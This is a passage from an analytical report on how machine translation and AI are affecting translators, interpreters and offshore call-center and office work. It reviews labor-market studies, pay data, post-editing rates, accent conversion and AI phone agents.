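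None of these studies is about translation, but they bear on which foreigners could benefit from it. If clients choose by price, freelancers in low-wage countries have an advantage, and American and British ones lose one justification for a higher rate. If clients choose by past reviews, people who have already worked on the platform have the advantage. A Vietnamese designer using translation software to apply for English-speaking jobs for the first time would charge little but have no reviews. Whether price or reviews matter more probably depends on how much a client stands to lose from a bad hire.

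### From a sale to a job

Baldwin treated the eBay result as evidence about freelancers, but hiring a person differs from buying a ring. An eBay buyer has to understand a title, and once the parcel arrives the seller's language no longer matters. That one-time effort is why the effect was largest for cheap items. In a job, the language barrier lasts as long as the work does, and the effort of overcoming it grows with the size of the contract. The eBay pattern therefore doesn't mean that small jobs will go abroad before large ones.

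Machine translation also has to be right many times in a row. The table shows how different levels of accuracy would affect a job that takes 50 messages, if errors occur at random.

| Share of translations that are acceptable | Bad translations in 50 messages, on average | Chance that all 50 are acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 82% (eBay titles before the change) | 9 | Practically zero |
| 90% (eBay titles after it) | 5 | 0.5% |
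| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Sales grew when the share of readable titles rose from 82 to 90%. The same improvement would have made little difference in a long working relationship, because misunderstandings would still have been frequent. An improvement from 99 to 99.9% would hardly affect shopping but could matter a great deal for jobs. So translation may affect jobs later than it affected trade in goods, and the small effects of older software are weak evidence about what today's software will do. The table exaggerates the problem because people notice many mistakes and ask again. Mistakes cause trouble when they read smoothly and so go unnoticed, which was Weber's worry.

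The size of the eBay effect doesn't suggest that many jobs would move either. Under the formula from the trade statistics, 10.9% more sales corresponds to a cost reduction of 1.5% if buyers switch easily between sellers (s = 8) and 2.6% if they switch less easily (s = 5). In the invented example, a 2.6% reduction would lower the cost of the foreign letter-writer from 32.40 to about 31.60 euros an hour, which is still more than the local worker's 30. But the upgrade was modest, and it replaced software that already translated four titles in five correctly. Going from no translation to good translation should have a much larger effect.

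Trust may be a bigger obstacle than language to hiring freelancers abroad. Galdin and Silbert estimate that clients valued a coder at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th, in a market where no bid exceeded $250. Translation software doesn't help clients tell the two apart, and AI-written proposals make it harder. An eBay buyer who chooses badly loses the price of the item, but an insurer whose freelancer misstates a deadline in a letter may have to pay the customer's claim, and will have trouble recovering the money from someone in another country. This favors work that clients can check on delivery, such as code they can run, over work whose mistakes surface months later.

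Brynjolfsson warned against generalizing from the result, because on eBay "not a lot of other changes had to happen" for the technology to produce gains. Hiring abroad requires many other changes, from payroll to supervision. The shopping platform in Fang and colleagues' study already relied on Filipino agents, so it only had to add translation to an existing service. Companies that already have staff abroad are therefore the most likely to move more work there when translation improves.

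The freelancing studies also leave out the workers whom language protects most. They cover platforms where most business is in English, so the non-native speakers they study could already work in English and now write it better. The roughly 2% gain on Upwork can't be applied to Danish or Japanese, because hardly any foreigners do paid work in those languages. The effect there depends on whether people who don't know the language start to win contracts in it, and no platform study seems to have counted them.

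## Employment and pay of translators

Before good translation software existed, an employer who needed to cross a language barrier usually paid a translator or interpreter. If the barrier has become cheaper to cross, their jobs and pay should be among the first to fall. Much of the evidence is American, because the United States has counted translators for years and most studies use American data or English-language freelancing platforms.

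### Google Translate in 695 American labor markets

Google released its translation tool as a phone app in 2010, and people used it much more in some places than in others. Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) compared 695 local labor markets in the United States, using search interest in Google Translate to measure use. Translator employment grew more slowly where use was higher. In an essay for the CONVOCO! foundation, Frey estimated the shortfall at about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023.

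The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 78,300 translators and interpreters in 2023. By this estimate, there would have been about 106,000 without machine translation. Employers never created the missing jobs, roughly a quarter of that total, so nobody was laid off from them.

Secondhand accounts also give the estimate behind the total. According to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of machine-made lecture notes, each 1% rise in the use of machine translation lowered the growth of translator employment by 0.7 percentage points. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) gives 0.71% but does not make clear whether this means percent or percentage points. Frey's essay gives only the total of 28,000, which is safer to quote.

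Search interest and translator jobs could be linked for other reasons. A city with many new immigrants probably has more people using Google Translate and more hospitals hiring interpreters, which would hide any harm from the software. A city where employers are cutting costs may have fewer translators and more people using a free tool, which would exaggerate the harm. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore counted only the differences in use that they could predict from an instrumental variable, an outside factor connected to translators' jobs only through use of the software, much as Peri and Sparber used distance from the Mexican border.

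They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the calculation where translation software should make no difference, for example in an occupation unrelated to languages. An effect there would mean that cities with many searches differed from other cities for some other reason. The placebo tests supported their result.

Gomes's *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, published on the website of the translation-software company wxrks, reports a different objection from the company's founder, Gabriel Fairman. He argues that ordinary people search for Google Translate to read web pages, while large companies buy most paid translation through long-term contracts with agencies. Placebo tests don't settle this, because they check whether something else explains the link, not whether searches measure the right thing. But if searches were only a noisy measure of what companies do, the noise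 would normally make a real effect look smaller and wouldn't create one.

Fairman also pointed out that agencies rarely advertise for translators because they already have lists of freelancers. This does not affect the translator result, which comes from employment data rather than job advertisements.

The objection weakens the 28,000 estimate more. A comparison of cities shows that translators did worse in some places than in others, but a national total requires assumptions about places where use of machine translation was low. Translators can also work from anywhere. When a bank in Miami switches to software, the freelancer who loses the contract may live in Cleveland, and then the comparison understates the harm. Fairman suggested that the missing American jobs may exist in Brazil or Vietnam instead. Some probably do, since any bilingual person can compete for translation work. However,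 such work would show up on online platforms, where the number of translation projects has fallen steeply.

### Demand for languages in other jobs

Many workers who are not translators use a foreign language on the job, such as a receptionist in a Miami clinic who speaks Spanish to patients. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also studied job advertisements and found that better machine translation reduced demand for skills in all five languages they examined: Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Frey reports smaller declines in IT and engineering, which he attributes to the more complex conversations in those jobs. The declines may also be smaller because employers in these fields rarely asked for languages to begin with.

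This language advantage differs from the one that protects Danish office workers. When a clinic stops asking for Spanish, bilingual Americans lose an advantage, and many of them are immigrants or their children. Americans who speak only English gain because they can now apply, but the clinic still asks for English. Employers seem willing to use software for a language they need some of the time, which is weak evidence that they would accept it for the language in which they do most of their work.

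### Freelancers after Google's neural system

Freelancers work job by job, so a change in demand affects them sooner than employees. In *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* (2024), Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal studied a large freelancing platform around 2016 and 2017, when Google introduced neural translation for one group of languages at a time. The number of translation jobs fell, both in total and for individual translators. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that the number fell considerably for the languages the new system covered.

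The system reduced demand more for translation of analytical texts than for translation of texts with cultural or emotional content. In a review of research on AI and jobs, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025) report that demand for analytical translation fell by 13 to 20%, a large effect given that the software was much worse than today's.

Employers elsewhere kept hiring over the same years. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. The OECD concluded that machine translation had not replaced their work in that period, though it worried that correcting machine output would lower their pay. Demand for freelancers could still have fallen, since an agency that needs fewer of them may keep advertising for staff.

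### Freelancers after ChatGPT

*AI and Jobs* estimates that ChatGPT cut translators' earnings by about 30%, based on a comparison with construction designers. Qiao, Rui and Xiong matched each translator with a designer who had similar experience, pay and ratings, and followed both groups from May 2022 to October 2023. The two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT came out. Afterwards, translators also took on 9.0% fewer jobs than the designers.

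The estimated 9.0% fall in jobs is probably too small. The average translator on the platform took 0.43 jobs a month and in most months had none. Because zero has no logarithm, Qiao and colleagues presumably added 1 to every number before taking logs. A 9% fall in 1.43 is 0.13 jobs, or about 30% of 0.43. This rough new calculation uses all translators on the platform, not just the matched ones, but it would explain why jobs seemed to fall so much less than earnings.

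Other methods gave smaller estimates of the fall in earnings. The estimate was 24% when each market was allowed its own trend and 15% when the comparison group was a weighted mix of designers.

The comparison with construction designers may have skewed the estimate for translators. Ten of the other twelve occupations that Qiao and colleagues studied gained jobs relative to the designers, and photographers gained the most, about 24%. ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused photographers' gain by October 2023. More plausibly, construction designers were losing work for some other reason, such as higher interest rates. If so, translators lost more than the study estimates.

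The number of jobs fell by about 14% for experienced translators and 4% for the rest. Qiao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may translate so well that experience no longer wins much extra work, or that experienced translators may have anticipated this and begun to leave. Living in the United States made no difference to how much work translators lost.

Data from other platforms also show a decline. In a study of more than three million freelance job postings, reported by the Oxford Internet Institute, demand for writing and translation fell after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found declines of 20 to 50% in such work across the studies they reviewed.

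### Why better software can first help translators and then hurt them

Translators have used software for decades, and for much of that time their numbers grew. Qiao and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI can do a share a of the tasks in each job. AI lowers a translator's cost per job from c to (1 − a) × c. It also lowers demand, because some clients now use the software without a translator. S(a) stands for the size of the market, which shrinks faster and faster as a rises. With n competing translators, and b measuring how much the price falls when they do one more job, each translator does

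q = (S(a) − (1 − a) × c) / (b × (n + 1))

jobs. As AI improves, q rises while the cost saving, c, is larger than the loss of market, and falls after that. Qiao and colleagues call the turning point the inflection point. Here is an invented example with nine translators, c = 40 euros, b = 1 and S(a) = 100 − 60a².

| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs per translator | Price per job (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- |
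| 0% | 6.0 | 46 |
| 33% (the inflection point) | 6.7 | 33 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 27 |
| 80% | 5.4 | 13 |

In this example the price falls from the start, even while translators get more work. Their profits still rise until the inflection point, because each job takes less time.

The model implies that once AI begins to take work from an occupation, further improvement can't reverse the loss. Qiao and colleagues tested this by estimating separate effects for ChatGPT's first release and for GPT-4, which followed in March 2023. Consistent with the model, none of the 13 occupations lost work after the first release and gained it after the second. Translators lost work both times, though the second loss was small and only weakly significant. The test was fairly easy to pass, since only three occupations lost work after the first release. If construction designers were doing badly for reasons other than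 AI, some of the apparent gains in other occupations weren't due to AI.

The American results also raise doubts about whether there was ever a period when software helped translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimate that machine translation was already holding down translators' employment in the 2010s, when the technology was much worse than it is now.

### American jobs and pay up to 2026

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026) found that the number of translators and interpreters employed in the United States had fallen markedly in five years. Their share of all American jobs was almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wage was consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. These figures exclude freelancers. On major online marketplaces, new translation projects fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

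The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a count that includes the self-employed, who made up 32% of the occupation in 2023. The bureau's ten-year projections have become much more pessimistic.

| Starting year | Jobs in that year | Projection | Expected openings per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | About 61,000 | 78,500 by 2024 (up 29%) | – |
| 2016 | 68,200 | 80,300 by 2026 (up 18%) | – |
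| 2023 | 78,300 | 80,100 by 2033 (up 2%) | 7,500 |
| 2024 | 75,300 | Little or no change by 2034 | 6,900 |
| 2025 | – | Up 2% by 2035 | 6,000 |

The first projection, which the American Translators Association cited as a sign of strong demand, was only about 4% too high. The second, reported by the trade publication Slator, looks unlikely to be met, since the occupation would have had to add 5,000 jobs between 2024 and 2026. The latest projection, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is for 2% growth over ten years, or only about 150 new jobs a year, so nearly all of the 6,000 yearly openings would come from people who leave or retire.

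This count shows a milder decline than the Financial Times does. The 2024 figure, which Maryland's office for deaf and hard-of-hearing people took from the bureau, was still 10% higher than in 2016, about the same growth as in American employment as a whole. It is odd that the series with freelancers declined less, since freelancers should be losing work faster. Some translators who lost staff jobs may have turned to freelancing, and they still count as employed even if they have little work. The sources also disagree about the 2010s. The Financial Times found that growth nearly stopped around 2010, while the American Translators Association, citing Census data, said that employment nearly doubled between 2008 and 2015.

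Both sources count translators and interpreters together, which probably hides part of the decline. If interpreters gained jobs while translators lost them, the total could change very little.

In 2016 the median translator or interpreter earned about 25% more than the median American worker. By the spring of 2025, according to Slator, the gap was about 20%. This is compatible with the Financial Times figure if the newspaper compared translators with the mean wage, which very high earners pull up. The median for translators was $59,440 in 2024, according to MyFuture's *Interpreters and Translators*, and $60,170 in May 2025, a rise of 1.2%, less than inflation. Over the nine years from 2016 it rose by 30%, while consumer prices rose by about a third. Pay has therefore fallen only a little in real terms for people who still have the job. The medians don't include those who left, and they are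 a poor measure of how freelancers who can't find enough work are doing.

The translation industry has not done much better than its workers. Frey reports that its American revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, an increase of 10%, but consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period.

### More translators in China

China seems to be an exception. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reported on a talk by Peng Tianyang, head of the graduate translation school at Beijing International Studies University. Citing a 2026 industry report, Peng put the number of people working in translation in China at 6.867 million, growing by 0.9% a year.

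The same report found that the industry's output fell in 2025. Together, the figures suggest that the average translator brought in less. Peng advised against too much pessimism because the statistics leave out technology companies that now sell AI translation. That is little comfort to translators, who lost the work that moved to those companies. The headcount is also about 90 times that of the United States, so it must include many people who translate only as part of another job.

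In China, companies now deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks with no human involvement, and about 40% as machine translations that a person corrects. But clients still want people to do some of the work. When asked what they need, 60.0% named written translation, 73.0% in-person interpreting, and 52.4% AI translation.

Prospective translators may be less confident. The Monterey institute in California, one of the world's best-known translation schools, announced in 2025 that it would end its in-person graduate programs in the summer of 2027.

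### Post-editing

In post-editing, an agency runs a text through translation software and pays a freelancer to check the result against the original and fix the mistakes. Agencies expect this to be much faster than translating from scratch, so they pay less per word. In 2023, Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported that post-edited translation cost about 40% less.

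Translators told the Financial Times about steeper cuts. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English to Czech, said one big agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator working between Spanish, English and Estonian said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

Whether hourly pay falls depends on how much faster translators work. Suppose a subtitle translator used to finish six minutes of video an hour.

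| Work | Minutes of video per hour (invented) | Pay per minute of video | Pay per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating from scratch | 6 | $5.00 | $30 |
| Post-editing at the same speed | 6 | $1.50 | $9 |
| Post-editing twice as fast | 12 | $1.50 | $18 |
| Post-editing 3.3 times as fast | 20 | $1.50 | $30 |

To earn as much as before, the translator can spend only three minutes on each minute of video, including watching it. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the newspaper that careful post-editing was "two or three times harder" than translating, because he has to check two texts against each other. A translator who works that carefully could earn less than the second row shows. Translators therefore have an incentive to let mistakes through, and the agency may not notice them for a long time.

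Čermoch said the job had lost the parts he loved. Moorkens, Way and Lankford argue in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) that translators object less to the software than to how agencies use it, cutting texts into repetitive fragments and imposing the terms. They report anecdotal evidence that people are leaving the industry and that subtitlers are in short supply, while demand for high-quality translation persists at the expensive end of the market. They also find technology-related jobs in the industry are doing fairly well, so a linguist who understands the software may still have good prospects.

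Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and that less skilled people are taking it on. This fits Qiao and colleagues' finding that experienced freelancers lost more work, and favors their second explanation, that the best translators chose to leave. Post-editing may also be temporary. The newspaper heard that more companies are satisfied with raw machine translation and are beginning to drop the human check.

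Hardly anyone but Czech speakers can write Czech subtitles, so Čermoch had as much protection from foreign labor as a worker can have. No foreigner undercut him, but his rate at that agency still fell by 70%. This is one translator at one agency, but direct automation would look like this in any job that consists mostly of writing in a small language.

### Interpreters

Interpreters work with speech, usually live, and software has threatened them less than translators so far. Qiao and colleagues estimated that freelancers in language tutoring and interpretation took on about 7% fewer jobs after ChatGPT. Their estimated earnings also fell, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. The study doesn't separate the two occupations, and tutors may account for much of the decline. The data end in October 2023, before live speech translation became good enough to use in meetings.

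Some demand for interpreters doesn't depend on how well software translates spoken languages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects video relay services, in which an interpreter signs a phone conversation for a deaf caller, to increase demand for American Sign Language interpreters. American rules on checking machine translations for patients also give hospitals a reason to keep language staff.

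AI has also changed interpreters' working conditions. For *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed half a dozen employees of LanguageLine Solutions, an American company that provides interpreters by phone. The company introduced an AI scheduling program in 2025. Sara Ramirez, a Spanish interpreter in Texas, said that she used to have a few minutes between calls and now sometimes has 15 seconds, and that whole shifts disappear at short notice. In a union survey of 161 workers, most reported high levels of burnout, though the union is trying to organize the company, so the respondents may be unhappier than their colleagues. Still, the complaint is that the employer gets more calls out of each interpreter, which would make little sense if demand for interpreters had collapsed.

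### From translators to other workers

Translators are paid to overcome the language barrier, so their losses are good evidence that overcoming it has become cheaper, but they don't show that foreigners have taken jobs the barrier protected. If Danes used free software only to read English websites, translators would still lose work, with no effect on anyone else's job in Denmark.

The drop in translators' rates would not by itself move much office work abroad, either. If the Danish insurer hired a letter-writer in Manila who knows no Danish, it would have to pay a professional to translate every letter. At four letters an hour, 250 words each and 10 cents a word, translation would cost 100 euros an hour, before the letter-writer's own pay. If post-editing halved the rate, translation would still cost 50 euros an hour, while the local worker costs 30, so the insurer would keep the local worker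 at either rate.

The job becomes worth moving only when the insurer is willing to send customers letters that no Danish speaker has checked. The most relevant evidence from the translation industry is therefore the share of work that companies deliver without a human check (nearly 30% in China), not the number of translators. An insurer will probably reach that point later than a company that translates product listings. If it still needs a person to write the letters by then, the new jobs will show up in hiring by outsourcing firms in places like Manila.

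## Customer service and office work sent abroad

Outsourcing firms answer calls and process paperwork for other companies, mostly from places where wages are low and enough people speak the customers' language. The places they chose show which languages protect workers in rich countries. Since 2025 these firms have begun to use software that could make their staff's language skills less important.

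### Where the work went

Work in English went mainly to India and the Philippines. *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), from the country's outsourcing association, IBPAP, puts the Philippine industry at 1.89 million workers in 2025. That is 17% of such jobs worldwide, and only India has more. The total includes call centers and office work such as health-care administration.

French companies send calls to former French colonies and protectorates where many people speak French, chiefly Morocco, Tunisia, Senegal and Madagascar. Companies in Dalian, a Chinese port that Japan ruled until 1945, do data entry, bookkeeping and phone support in Japanese. Many people in the region study Japanese, and the two languages share many written characters, so Japanese forms are easier to process than Japanese phone calls. The trade statistics listed no other country that shares Japanese, but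 enough people in Dalian learned the language to support this industry.

German-language work went to Central and Eastern Europe. Poland's business service centers, which do accounting, IT support and customer service for foreign companies, employed 164,600 people in 2015 and 488,700 in early 2025, according to Grafton Recruitment's *Business services 2026* (2026). Grafton also analyzed 10,915 Polish job advertisements that asked for a foreign language other than English, and 51% were for German speakers. The table converts Grafton's percentages into numbers of advertisements and compares them with the population of each language's main customer country.

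| Language | Share of the advertisements | Advertisements (approximate) | Per million people in the main country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 51.0% | 5,560 | 66 |
| French | 15.0% | 1,640 | 24 |
| Dutch | 3.8% | 420 | 23 |
| Danish | 1.7% | 190 | 32 |
| Swedish | 1.2% | 130 | 12 |

Relative to the populations of Denmark and France, there are more job advertisements in Poland for Danish speakers than for French speakers. Some of these jobs are probably in sales at Polish exporters rather than in offshored services, and 190 advertisements is a small number. Still, the need for Danish doesn't keep all office work in Denmark.

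Few Poles or Bulgarians grow up hearing Danish, so some employers recruit foreigners who have studied it. Sofia University's *TELUS Digital Bulgaria is seeking Nordic language speakers* (2025), on the website of its language faculty, advertised jobs for speakers of Danish, Swedish and Norwegian. Other employers move native speakers to a cheaper country. TELUS Digital Bulgaria's *Rent-a-Car Customer Service Consultant (German & English)*, an advertisement on the German employment agency's website, offers German speakers help with moving to Sofia. Employers in Spain, Portugal and Greece also bring in Scandinavians, though many struggle to recruit them, according to Europe Language Jobs' *How to Recruit Nordic Talent in Southern Europe* (2026), written for its clients.

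The Danish language does not protect workers in Denmark from competition by Danes who move to Sofia, but this competition is limited because few Danes want to live in Bulgaria on Bulgarian pay.

### What employers pay for a scarce language

Call centers pay more to people who speak hard-to-find languages. This premium is the nearest thing to a direct price for the language barrier, because it is the difference in pay between people in the same city who do similar work.

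Grafton reports that speaking German or French raises pay in Polish centers by 20 to 30% on average, and that Scandinavian languages tend to bring the highest salaries. A 2026 advertisement for customer support and content moderation jobs in Sofia, *Norwegian, German, Dutch, French, Polish & Danish Speakers Wanted*, offers 1,280 to 2,100 euros a month, depending on the role and the applicant's command of the language, plus about 150 euros toward rent. German speakers in Poland earn 1,500 to 3,000 euros, according to the recruiting page of TTEC, an outsourcing company.

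A premium of 20 to 30% corresponds to a language factor of 1.2 to 1.3. In the invented example of the Danish letter-writer, the job stayed at home only if the factor was above 1.67, so German is a low barrier. If translation software were perfect and free, an employer in Poland could stop paying the premium and save 17 to 23% of a German speaker's wage. Losing the premium would matter to a German speaker in Kraków, but the saving is unlikely to decide whether a call center stays in Leipzig, since employers have been able to move such work to Poland for 20 years.

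The premium is a worse measure for Danish because it shows what employers pay the Danish speakers they manage to hire, not what it would cost to hire ten times as many. SpeakIt Jobs (2026), a recruiter, describes the same difference: French speakers have the most job openings, while speakers of Dutch and the Nordic languages earn the highest premiums because companies can't find enough fluent speakers. Translation software would affect Danish workers mainly by removing this shortage, which would let an employer in Sofia or Manila hire as many people as it liked.

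There is little sign yet that software has reduced the pay premium for language skills. Polish employers are dropping separate language bonuses, but the recruiter Grafton says they now put the money into base pay, and the wage gaps remain noticeable. Przemysław Siuda, who runs a service center for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, predicts in the same report that fluency will stop being a key skill. Recruiters such as Grafton and SpeakIt have an interest in saying that languages raise pay, so their publications might not be the first to report a fall in the premium.

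Growth in Poland has slowed sharply anyway. According to Simply Contact's *European CX Delivery Resilience* (2026), employment in the centers reached 500,500 in early 2026, only about 2% more than a year before, and four new centers opened in the first quarter, the slowest pace in a decade. Rising Polish wages are one likely reason. In XYZ's *Five trends shaping modern business services centers in Poland*, one industry forecaster expected employment to fall by about 1% in 2025, with new jobs in 2026 mainly in centers serving Germany and Scandinavia. By the industry's own count, employment did not fall.

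### Live translation during a call

When a Danish customer speaks to an agent who knows no Danish, software turns the customer's speech into text and translates it. The agent reads the translation on a screen or hears it in a synthetic voice, and the reply goes through the same steps back into Danish. *How real-time translation powers borderless, fast-moving contact center teams*, from the German translation company DeepL, still describes the fully spoken version as the next step, but Zendesk has since introduced a product in which both sides simply talk.

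When software translates a call, mistakes in transcription carry over into the translation. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) describes a call center whose staff used software that transcribed calls as they happened. They found it useful, but it often failed when customers had strong accents or spoke Cantonese, and it sometimes froze during calls of more than half an hour. That software was older than today's, and it only had to produce notes. An agent who relied on it to understand the customer would have been unable to follow the call when it failed.

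Translation also makes calls longer, which adds to their cost. In the invented example, a local worker cost 30 euros an hour and a foreign one 18, before any language costs. The table applies those figures to a call that would last six minutes without translation.

| Who takes the call | Length of the call | Cost (euros, invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local worker | 6 minutes | 3.00 |
| Foreign worker, with a two-second delay at each of 60 turns | 8 minutes | 2.40 |
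| Foreign worker, if calls get two-thirds longer | 10 minutes | 3.00 |
| Foreign worker, if the software waits for each speaker to finish | 12 minutes | 3.60 |

Older translation systems waited for each speaker to finish, which doubled the length of calls and made using foreign workers more expensive than hiring locally. With a two-second delay, the foreign worker is cheaper. Delay alone probably no longer keeps this work in the country, though calls also get longer when people have to repeat themselves, and some customers will hang up.

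It is unclear how many agents now serve customers in a language they don't speak. Teleperformance, a French company now called TP and one of the world's largest call-center operators, says in *Automated translation services* that more than 80 long-term clients use its translation tool, which covers over 140 languages and dialects. The company doesn't say whether any client moved jobs as a result. A client may use the tool only for the occasional caller who speaks an unexpected language, which wouldn't put any local workers out of a job.

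TP also owns the telephone interpreting company LanguageLine. Teleperformance's *2026 first half results* (2026) reports that LanguageLine's billed minutes rose consistently in the second quarter. Many companies evidently still pay a person to interpret, even though the same group offers a cheaper tool.

### Changing agents' accents

Accent conversion software plays an Indian agent's English words to the customer in an accent closer to American, almost immediately. TP began using it in Indian call centers in early 2025, and its deputy chief executive, Thomas Mackenbrock, said that Indian agents are sometimes hard to understand (Taipei Times, 2025). By CX Today's count in *12 of the Top 20 Customer Service BPOs*, 12 of the 20 largest customer-service outsourcers now alter their agents' accents.

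The same article reports that users of software from Sanas, the best-known supplier, cut the average time per call by 8 to 12% and solved 14 to 15% more problems on the first call. These figures describe satisfied Sanas customers. *AI Accent Conversion for Call Centers Improving Live Customer Conversations*, from another seller, Omind, advises against quoting any percentage until a company has compared similar calls, because the season, a new script or a change in staffing can also shorten calls. TP isn't neutral either, since it invested $13 million in Sanas, according to TechSpot.

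Even if the figures are right, saving a tenth of a Filipino agent's time adds little to the advantage of lower pay. Filipino call-center workers earn between $243 and $1,948 a month, and American ones about $2,866 on average, according to Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*. Accent conversion could matter more. Some companies kept their calls in the United States because customers complained about accents, and the technology could persuade them to move the work abroad. That would remove some of the little protection that American and British workers have left. It would not weaken Danish workers' protection, because a foreign agent would still have to speak Danish.

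### Whether offshore call centers are growing

Rogelberg's August 2026 article presents the case that AI has not hurt offshore workers. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, pointed out that call-center employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. He attributes this to the Jevons paradox, arguing that when AI makes calls cheaper, companies buy more of them.

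The figure of 2 million workers is too high for call centers alone. It is close to the industry association's total for all outsourced services, about 1.9 million. The contact center association counts fewer people, and growth is slowing.

| Year | Philippine contact-center workers (millions) | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1.51 | 9.4% |
| 2024 | 1.62 | about 7% |
| 2025 | 1.68 | 4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.73 | 3% |

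The 2023 figure comes from the research firm Everest Group, the next two from Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026), and the forecast from the Manila Bulletin (2026). Everest Group may count slightly differently, so the 7% is the least certain. The industry association had planned on 2.5 million jobs in outsourced services as a whole by 2028. In August 2026 it lowered this to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, Nearshore Americas reported, so the association now considers it possible that the industry will shrink.

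Slok also noted that unemployment has fallen in the Philippines and India, but national unemployment is a poor measure of what is happening in call centers. Outsourced services accounted for 3.8% of Philippine employment in 2024, according to AMRO, an economic research organization for East and Southeast Asia. If a tenth of those workers lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by less than half a percentage point, which hiring in other industries could easily offset.

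Global call-center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. It had fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-center employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, and has since stalled or shrunk while other office work kept growing. Only 10.8% of the workers who moved to other jobs entered better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Revelio builds its data largely from online professional profiles, which probably cover Filipino call-center workers less well than American office staff.

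Both accounts can be true, because companies can move calls to cheaper countries while AI reduces the number of calls that people answer. The Philippine industry can also grow by taking work from other places, and its share of the world's outsourcing jobs rose from 15% in 2022 to 17% in 2025. TP's revenue fell by 1.7% in the first half of 2026 after adjusting for exchange rates and acquisitions, partly because its clients kept moving work offshore, where TP presumably charges less for the same call. Its business in Egypt grew quickly, and ordinary customer service still grew slightly in both of its regions. In November the company cut its forecast for the year from flat or slightly rising revenue to a fall of 1.5 to 2.5%, according to ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026).

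None of these counts separates workers by the language they use with customers, so the growth in the Philippines could include agents who serve Danes through translation software. Such agents probably account for a tiny part of that growth at most, because the industry there developed around serving customers in English and its growth has slowed as the software improved.

### AI agents that need no foreign worker

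An AI phone agent recognizes the caller's speech. A language model then works out the request, looks up the order or policy and writes a reply, which the software speaks. In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant, which answers written messages in dozens of languages, was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. Rogelberg reports that in September 2025 Marc Benioff of Salesforce, a software company, said it had cut 4,000 customer-service jobs.

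Some of the first jobs lost to AI had already moved abroad. Hundreds of jobs were lost when Commonwealth Bank of Australia ended an arrangement with offshore contractors after introducing AI, according to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. In South Africa, AI now handles much of the routine work and leaves agents with harder, longer calls, outsourcing managers told Whitehead (2026) in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*. Their firms mostly serve English speakers abroad, so this doesn't show how well AI works in smaller languages.

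Phone calls are harder for AI than written chats. In March 2026, *τ-Voice* tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on simulated calls to a shop, in English. The agents completed an average of 55% of tasks on clean audio, but only 38% with background noise, accents and natural interruptions. Accents alone lowered the completion rate by 10 points on average, though they hardly affected Google's agent. These systems are already several months old, and a company can pass failed calls to a person. For Spanish, *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compared three ways of building an agent, using lines that one person had recorded through a headset. The recordings never passed through the telephone network, so the paper describes its speech-recognition results as optimistic.

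The clearest sign of automation in many languages comes from content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts, which TP calls Trust & Safety. This work employed people who know small languages such as Danish, because moderators had to read the posts. The advertisement in Sofia recruits for both customer support and content moderation. TP reports a sharp decline in this business and, in its American region, attributes it to faster automation and tougher competition. Without it, the company's revenue would have grown by 1.7% in the first half of 2026 instead of falling by 1.7%. If moderation made up a tenth of revenue a year earlier, it must have shrunk by about a third. TP doesn't break the decline down by language, so the loss could be largest in English.

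Individual companies' stories can't show how common any of this is. A company that fails with AI agents or translation seldom announces it, and those that succeed have reasons to exaggerate. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made its announcement, and in 2025 its chief executive conceded the cuts had gone too far and said the company would hire people again. Most of these stories also lack a comparison group. Companies' plans are even weaker evidence. *Konecta plans 700 Lisbon jobs as it opens AI-focused delivery center* (Macayan, 2026) reports that Konecta, a Spanish outsourcing company, intends to add about 700 jobs in Lisbon at a center focused on AI, bringing its staff there to 2,000 by the end of 2027. The plan suggests that Konecta still expects to need people in Western Europe, but it hasn't hired them yet.

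### Which reaches small-language countries first

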